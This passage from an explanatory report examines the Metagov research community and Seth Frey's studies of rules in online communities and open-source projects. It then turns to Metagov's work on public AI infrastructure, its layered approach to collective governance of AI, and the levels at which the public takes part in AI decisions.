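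Van Koevering and colleagues add evidence from Reddit data that track communities over time. A community's size was the strongest predictor of whether it would adopt new rules, regardless of what connected communities were doing. This supports the idea that growth leads to rules, but it doesn't show that the rules help. The researchers also found that new communities increasingly start with a ready-made set of rules.

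Frey and colleagues had suggested something similar as a design, in which platforms offer templates for different kinds of community. They worried that a large community's rulebook could burden a small one, so they proposed letting the small community copy the stages the larger one had gone through. A project like CommunityRule could try this by offering a series of constitutions for communities of different sizes.

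### Written rules and daily practice

Counting written rules doesn't show whether anyone follows them. *Do We Run How We Say We Run?* (Chakraborti, Atkisson and colleagues, 2023), which Frey co-wrote, addresses this problem by studying 208 projects in the Incubator of the Apache Software Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software. Incubator projects eventually either "graduate" into the foundation or retire.

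The researchers broke Apache's policies into 422 rules. They used language models to find routine activities in developers' emails and match about 490,000 of them to 42 topics that the policies also covered, such as licensing and voting. Topics with more rules did not account for significantly more of the developers' routine activity (correlation 0.23, p = 0.13). But developers' descriptions of their activities resembled the policies more closely on heavily regulated topics (correlation 0.74). Chakraborti and colleagues interpret this as a sign that developers had internalized the policies.

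The method may explain part of the second result, because the researchers scored each activity by its similarity to the closest rule on the same topic, and a topic with many rules offers more chances of a close match. An email can also sound like a policy without showing that anyone complied with it.

Neither the amount of activity on the five most regulated topics nor its resemblance to policy predicted graduation. Some other measures did:

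- Projects with one standard deviation more routine activity on patches (proposed changes to the code) had about 2.7 times the odds of graduating.
- Projects whose activity matched Apache's voting policy more closely, again by one standard deviation, had about 2.5 times the odds.
- Projects with more activity around reports to the Incubator had much lower odds, probably because Apache asks struggling projects to report more often.

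Of the results in these studies, the one on voting comes closest to evidence that a decision procedure helps. But proper votes are also easier to hold in a project with committed members, so the procedure may be a sign of a healthy project more than a cause of its health.

In their 2025 follow-up, Noori and colleagues collected the written constitutions of 637 projects on GitHub and compared the first version of each with the latest. Among the projects with enough text to compare, the average number of role types rose from 3.5 to 4.0, and the average number of action types rose from 3.9 to 4.5. More than half of each increase disappeared when the researchers compared equal amounts of text. Only 279 projects had versions from different days. The share of rules about project leaders hardly changed, so the documents don't show founders giving up power.

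### What would count as better governance?

People also disagree about what good governance is. Korpas, Frey and Tan (2023) analyzed 3,710 survey responses in *Political, economic, and governance attitudes of blockchain users*. The paper was joint work with Metagov, since Korpas and Tan both listed it as an affiliation. Respondents were polarized over how governance power should be distributed and whether outsiders should regulate blockchains. Their politics correlated with their views on who should make decisions, and the blockchain they belonged to correlated with their views on governance. One DAO may therefore object to a voting tool that another considers fair.

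Frey mostly avoids this question in his studies by measuring things like returning players, the number of rules and graduation from an incubator. The results can show which arrangements are associated with survival, and they give evidence against the simple idea that every community does better with more rules. However, the studies can't separate a tool's effect from that of the people who chose to install it.

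An experiment could do that. Researchers could randomly give PolicyKit to half of the communities that want it, then compare the two groups on how many members take part in decisions and whether anyone manages to replace an administrator.

### Are the people the hard part?

Frey has argued that people matter more than tools. He gave a talk at DWeb Camp in July 2026, and a version for teenagers on the same day. In the abstract for *Decentralization is not a type of structure. It's a type of person*, Frey (2026) writes that the structures are the easy part of decentralization, and that new technology only makes this part easier. He thinks the hard part is for people to make those structures second nature, and that decentralization lacks people with a lot of training in working both collaboratively and autonomously.

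This is a serious challenge to Metagov's tools, and to Modular Politics, which Frey helped to write. The Gateway could carry the result of a vote from Loomio to Open Collective, but people would still need to know how to write a sensible proposal and accept losing. The history of open-source software also gives Frey some support. When Python's developers replaced their single leader with an elected board, they collected proposals through the system they already used for changes to the programming language. They had decades of practice in working together and could improvise the software. Noori and colleagues write that such transitions are happening "in large part in spite of available models and tools".

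Participants in Metagov's work have raised a related concern. A first public call was about connecting discussion tools. Participants had asked about people and institutions, so Metagov and CrownShy's *Community Call* in March 2026 turned to those subjects.

The best reply is that people learn to govern by governing, and they need software that lets them. Members of a Facebook group that can't elect its moderators get no practice at running elections there. Frey made much the same argument in the abstract of an earlier talk, *Online communities as model systems for commons governance* (Frey, 2024), where he wrote that the best citizens of a large democracy are those who have "built and broken several small ones". If he is right, building governance tools is one way to train people to govern.

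Who gets practice in making rules depends on the tool. On a typical Minecraft server, the administrator gets most of it, and the other players mainly learn when to leave. PolicyKit could spread that practice because it lets ordinary members propose and change rules. The structures have not been easy to build either, as Metagov found with the Gateway.

The reply lacks evidence that people who practice governing in one community govern better in the next. Minecraft players keep the same ID when they move between servers, so researchers could in principle follow those who helped run one server and see how they do on another.

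## How did Metagov come to work on AI, and what has Frey said about it?

Metagov came to AI gradually. Its seminar schedule lists occasional talks on the subject from June 2021, when the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell spoke about the "normative infrastructure" that AI needs. In August 2022, Nick Vincent spoke about data leverage, the power people have over AI companies that need their data. Metagov began to give AI sustained attention in late 2023. On December 6, Tanusree Sharma presented Inclusive.AI, a project to involve underserved groups in democratic decisions about AI. From January 31 to February 21, 2024, Metagov held four consecutive weekly sessions on responsibilities in governing AI.

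Some of the earlier work carried over to AI. In *Constitutional agents for online governance*, Schneider observes that political systems combine mechanisms that leave room for judgment with predictable ones. On Reddit, for example, moderators argue about policy, while Automod applies the rules they program. He wants predictable mechanisms to check the power of agents that make decisions, and he presents Modular Politics as a base layer of this kind. This extension of the 2020 paper is Schneider's, not Frey's.

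### Public AI and its inference service

Public AI is both an idea and a project. The idea is that AI should be built and run as public infrastructure, accountable and open to the public. To promote it, Metagov offered $5,000 stipends to a writer, a video creator and a creative technologist. It also advertised for a fellow in Canada to do preparatory work for an "Airbus for AI", a laboratory that several middle-sized powers would build together to develop frontier models, the most capable kind. Tan, Cavello and Alek Krasodomski organized a separate Public AI seminar.

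The project's main product is the Public AI Inference Utility. Inference means running a trained model to answer requests. Public laboratories can train models and publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that others can run them. But Jourdan, Bailón Humpert and colleagues, including Tan, explain in *How Public AI delivers sovereign LLM inference on AWS and Intel* that the researchers then usually move on to their next project, and a business or public agency that wants to use the model has to find somewhere to run it. National supercomputing centers can't easily run it for them, since they aren't set up to serve the public around the clock.

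According to Public AI's *About the Inference Utility* (2025), the service opened with Apertus, a Swiss model, and SEA-LION v4, from Singapore. A user types a question on a website, and the software sends it to one of several computing clusters that partners have donated. Switzerland and Singapore each have their own system prompt, the instructions the model receives before the user's question. Public AI invites communities to decide what the prompt should be but describes no procedure for this.

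The bills are large for a volunteer project but small for a government. For the Apertus launch, the team planned to serve about 2,500 people at once from three groups of eight GPUs in Zurich. *Behind the scenes* (2026) puts the cost at about $124,000 in Amazon cloud credits over three months, though the credits lasted much longer than expected. Since then, Intel-backed machines with ordinary processors have run smaller models, including EuroLLM, Spain's ALIA models and the smaller version of Apertus.

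The service therefore depends on large technology companies for much of its capacity. Schneier on Security's *Rewiring Democracy Now* describes a similar dependence at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which publishes its data and code but relies on Google and NVIDIA for computing power. Public AI hopes that states and institutions will eventually provide stable funding, with advertising and paid tiers covering some of the cost.

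Civic Tech Field Guide's *a laboratory for digital governance* lists "Building Public AI with Libraries" among Metagov's projects. Metagov recommends public libraries as democratic local institutions that could host AI services, but there is little public evidence of how many do, which makes the library work harder to assess.

As of mid-2026, the Inference Utility was running and adding models. Tan has also taken a job outside Metagov. Harvard's Ash Center, where he is a policy fellow for 2026–27, lists him as interim chief technology officer of Current AI, while an undated Berkman Klein Center profile omits "interim". Both say he still leads product and strategy for public AI. Current AI is a much larger venture. According to Marketing Magazine's *Global Leaders Unite Towards a More Human-Centred AI Future*, it started with $400 million from governments, philanthropies and companies, and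 aimed to raise $2.5 billion.

### Splitting AI into layers

In November 2025, Metagov set out a broader approach in *Collective Governance for AI: Points of Intervention*. Schneider initiated and edited it. The contributors include Tan, Cavello and Zargham, but not Frey.

The contributors argue that AI looks like a single product that only an enormous company could control, which discourages people from trying. They compare governing AI to a hard math problem, which is easier to solve in smaller pieces. They divide AI into layers that include model design, data, training, tuning, hosting, public policy and culture, much as Modular Politics divides governance into components. For each layer, they offer strategies and projects that already exist. They avoid saying what good AI would look like because they hope communities will work this out by governing it.

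Suppose the sculpture group from the Modular Politics example wants an AI assistant to answer members' questions.

At the data layer, the group could decide whether AI developers may train on its archive of posts and photographs, and what they owe members in return. It might put the archive in a data trust, whose trustee must manage it in the interests of the people who supplied the data. Metagov's examples are the Transfer Data Trust and the Choral Data Trust, an experiment by Serpentine Galleries. Both had appeared at the Metagov Seminar earlier in 2025. Members could also label the photographs themselves, so that the categories reflect how sculptors talk about their work. Metagov cites Reliabl.ai for this. If the group wanted to check what an existing model was trained on, it could choose one with auditable training data, such as Apertus or Pythia.

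Tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a much smaller set of examples. At this stage, the group could decide how its assistant should behave. Members who had argued about obscene sculptures might write sample answers to questions about nudity, or vote on principles for the assistant to follow. They would need a model whose weights they could change. Metagov recommends open-weight models partly because they give users a choice of worldviews and moderation practices. A system prompt like Public AI's takes fewer resources, but it doesn't change the weights.

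At the hosting layer, the group could decide where the assistant runs and who can see members' questions. Metagov suggests several possibilities:

- members' own computers, with programs such as Ollama or Jan
- servers that a cooperative owns, such as Cosy AI's
- a public library
- a data center that uses renewable energy, such as GreenPT's

Schneider's lab has tried two of these. The University of Colorado Boulder (2026) reports that developers there tested an AI tool with Ollama and two models, Gemma and Llama, but dropped them because of their limited capability. They chose GreenPT instead, which uses renewable energy and has stronger privacy practices. The lab had a choice about energy and privacy, but a large company had designed the underlying model in every case. Gemma comes from Google, Llama comes from Meta, and the GreenPT model the lab uses is built on OpenAI's GPT-OSS.

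Metagov proposes to address this kind of problem through feedback loops, an idea it takes from the systems thinker Donella Meadows. In a feedback loop, a change in one part of a system changes another part, which then affects the first. For example, if developers train smaller and more efficient models, communities can afford to run them. More communities then have a reason to own their servers, and their demand could encourage developers to train more small models. Public AI's use of ordinary processors is some evidence for the first step. Metagov also expects that people who gain power over how AI is deployed will be able to put pressure on companies over how they train and tune it.

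### What Frey has said

Frey has made few public statements on AI, and they cover different topics. The most direct is a 20-minute talk that he and Chris Wray gave in San Francisco on March 16, 2025, at a conference run by Funding the Commons (2025). Wray, a philosopher and entrepreneur, had led a governance workshop at the Metagov Seminar in 2022. No recording of the talk appears to be public, so this section relies on its abstract.

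In the abstract of *Collective Intelligence vs Superintelligence*, Frey (2025) warns that AI-driven firms may operate under increasing returns to scale, which would make larger firms "perpetually more efficient than smaller ones". One firm could then dominate the world economy as a natural monopoly, a firm that can serve the market more cheaply than several firms could. Frey promises "potential responses" but doesn't name any in the abstract.

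A simple example shows how size could help. Suppose a company spends $1 billion to build a model and $10 a year to serve each customer. If it recovers the whole building cost in one year, its costs are as follows:

| Customers | Building cost per customer | Serving cost per customer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | $100 | $10 | $110 |
| 100 million | $10 | $10 | $20 |
| 500 million | $2 | $10 | $12 |
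| 1 billion | $1 | $10 | $11 |

A company with 10 million customers can't match the largest one's price. But a company with 500 million would only have to charge a dollar more, and it could make up for that with a better product. *AI and the Economy* (2026) concludes from this kind of cost structure that AI-intensive industries tend toward concentration. That is plausible, but high building costs alone could just as well lead to a few giant companies as to one.

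For size to help "perpetually", something else has to keep improving as firms grow. The best candidate is coordination. Large human organizations eventually become unwieldy, and *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) argues that the obstacles to unlimited growth seem intrinsic to humans but not to AI. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) makes this more precise with an example in which six programmers produce 3.6 units each working alone and 5.0 each in a shared firm. Output per person rises with firm size up to a point, then falls. More competent workers raise output without changing the best size, while better coordination increases the best size. Copies of one AI model should coordinate unusually well, because they share the same weights and can hand each other an entire codebase or a half-finished derivation.

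Frey's scenario therefore depends less on how intelligent AI becomes than on how well it coordinates. The best size would have to grow until it covered the whole market, and the six-programmer example doesn't show that it will.

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 fits dominance by a few firms better than dominance by one. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, writes that only a handful of firms and states can access the computing clusters needed for frontier models. Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, worries about "a small number of private firms". Smaller companies can also grow quickly with AI. *AI and the Economy* cites Medvi, a telehealth startup that was reportedly on track for about $1.8 billion in annual revenue with two employees, though it treats such cases as exceptional.

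Open-weight models further weaken the case for a monopoly, but mainly in serving models. GreenPT can compete for customers with a model built on OpenAI's weights, but it still relies on OpenAI or somebody else to train the next one. Public models don't yet fill that role. EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) quotes Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, as saying that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies".

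Frey has written a little more about AI on his blog, Enfascination. In *When policies are written by humans*, he calls large language models a "major milestone" for the computer analysis of policies. For example, one job advertisement might ask for five years of experience, three letters of reference and current certifications, while another lists a Ph.D., a J.D. and an M.A. Readers know that the first employer wants everything on the list and the second will accept any one degree, but the grammar doesn't indicate this. Older programs couldn't make this distinction well, and Frey thinks language models now plausibly can. This would help with his own studies of written rules.

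Two other posts on Enfascination bear on Metagov's AI work, although neither is about AI. In one, Frey argues that decentralizing technologies help established powers as well as newcomers, so what matters is whom they help faster. He points to American basketball, where results became more predictable over a century even though the leagues kept changing the rules to keep teams evenly matched. He concludes that a system must actively counter the accumulation of power, as taxes do. By this standard, publishing a model's weights isn't enough, because Amazon can use them as easily as a cooperative can.

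In the other post, he questions the hope that technology can make governance effortless. He cites a case from Nepal, where farmers stopped sharing water fairly after the state replaced their dirt irrigation canals with concrete ones that needed less upkeep. Maintaining the dirt canals had also maintained the farmers' obligations to each other. An AI agent that did all of a community's deliberating might have a similar effect, though Frey doesn't draw that conclusion.

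### How much power would communities gain?

The case of Schneider's lab suggests an obvious objection to Metagov's approach: communities could gain control of many layers while the companies that build frontier models lose nothing. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, provide a way to check. Amy Zhang is a co-author, as is Manon Revel, who led two of Metagov's AI sessions in 2024. Their Democracy Levels measure how much of a decision an authority, such as a company, has handed to a democratic process:

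- L0: The authority decides alone.
- L1: A democratic process gives advice when the authority asks for it.
- L2: The process produces finished rules, which take effect unless the authority amends or vetoes them by a method fixed in advance.
- L3: The results are binding.
- L4: Binding processes start automatically under set conditions, such as the planned release of a new model.
- L5: Democratic bodies also decide when and how such processes take place. This is metagovernance.

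Ovadya and colleagues rate Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI at only L1 because the company kept the final say. In that project, a roughly representative group of Americans proposed and evaluated principles for a model. Anthropic then removed duplicates, adjusted the wording and trained a research model on the result. Ovadya and colleagues rate Meta's Oversight Board at L4 when it rules on individual posts, but at L1 when it advises on policy. Meta didn't design the Board to represent the public.

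Metagov's examples have no official ratings, but the definitions suggest roughly these:

| Example | What the community decides | Likely level |
|---|---|---|
| Data trust | Who may use its members' data | Up to L5, if members control the trust's rules |
| National system prompt | What instructions a model receives | L1, unless Public AI commits to adopting the result |
| Cooperative server | Which models to run, and on what terms | Up to L5 |
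| Ollama on a laptop | Nothing collectively, since one person decides | Not applicable |

A cooperative can reach the top of the scale, but only for decisions about its own server. Its members have no say in what OpenAI trains or releases, so they remain at L0 for those decisions. In Collective Constitutional AI, participants had little power, but over a much more important decision. A data trust could give its members more power over such decisions if a developer needed its data and couldn't legally get them elsewhere. A few thousand photographs of sculptures probably wouldn't give it that much leverage.

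The Odyssean Institute criticizes consultation more harshly. In 2023, OpenAI funded ten teams to test democratic ways of gathering public input on AI, but it promised only to listen. The institute says this looks like market research. It also objects that the public's principles in Collective Constitutional AI affected just part of one training stage, and that some, such as "AI should be more convenient," were too vague to be useful. It cites the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, who thinks more participation is the wrong remedy and would rather make existing government agencies more democratic.

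The criticism of OpenAI's program is fair about authority, but advice can still have an effect, as it did when Anthropic later used one of the public's clauses to train a model it deployed. Ovadya and colleagues also give a good reason not to start at the top of the scale. A badly informed or unrepresentative process can make bad decisions, and at L3 the company would have to follow them. They want organizations to test how well a process works before binding themselves to it, and they hope the levels will expose companies that overstate how democratic they are.

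Metagov's reply, that change at one layer puts pressure on others, has less support. Its own example of collective bargaining is the agreement that ended the 2023 Hollywood actors' strike. The actors won limits on how studios use AI, which gave them real power over deployment, but the agreement bound the studios, not the companies that train the models. Users can put pressure on a developer only if they can switch to another, and the compute bottleneck leaves them few choices at the frontier. Garrido-Merchán identifies this bottleneck as one of the main limits on treating AI as a commons, along with free-riding and "openwashing", in which companies exaggerate how open their models are.

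Some of Metagov's other proposals would affect AI developers directly. Employees could own or help govern AI laboratories, governments could refuse to buy models that haven't passed an audit, and courts could hold companies responsible for what their models do. These measures seem more likely than a cooperative server to change how frontier developers behave, but a community can't adopt any of them by installing software.
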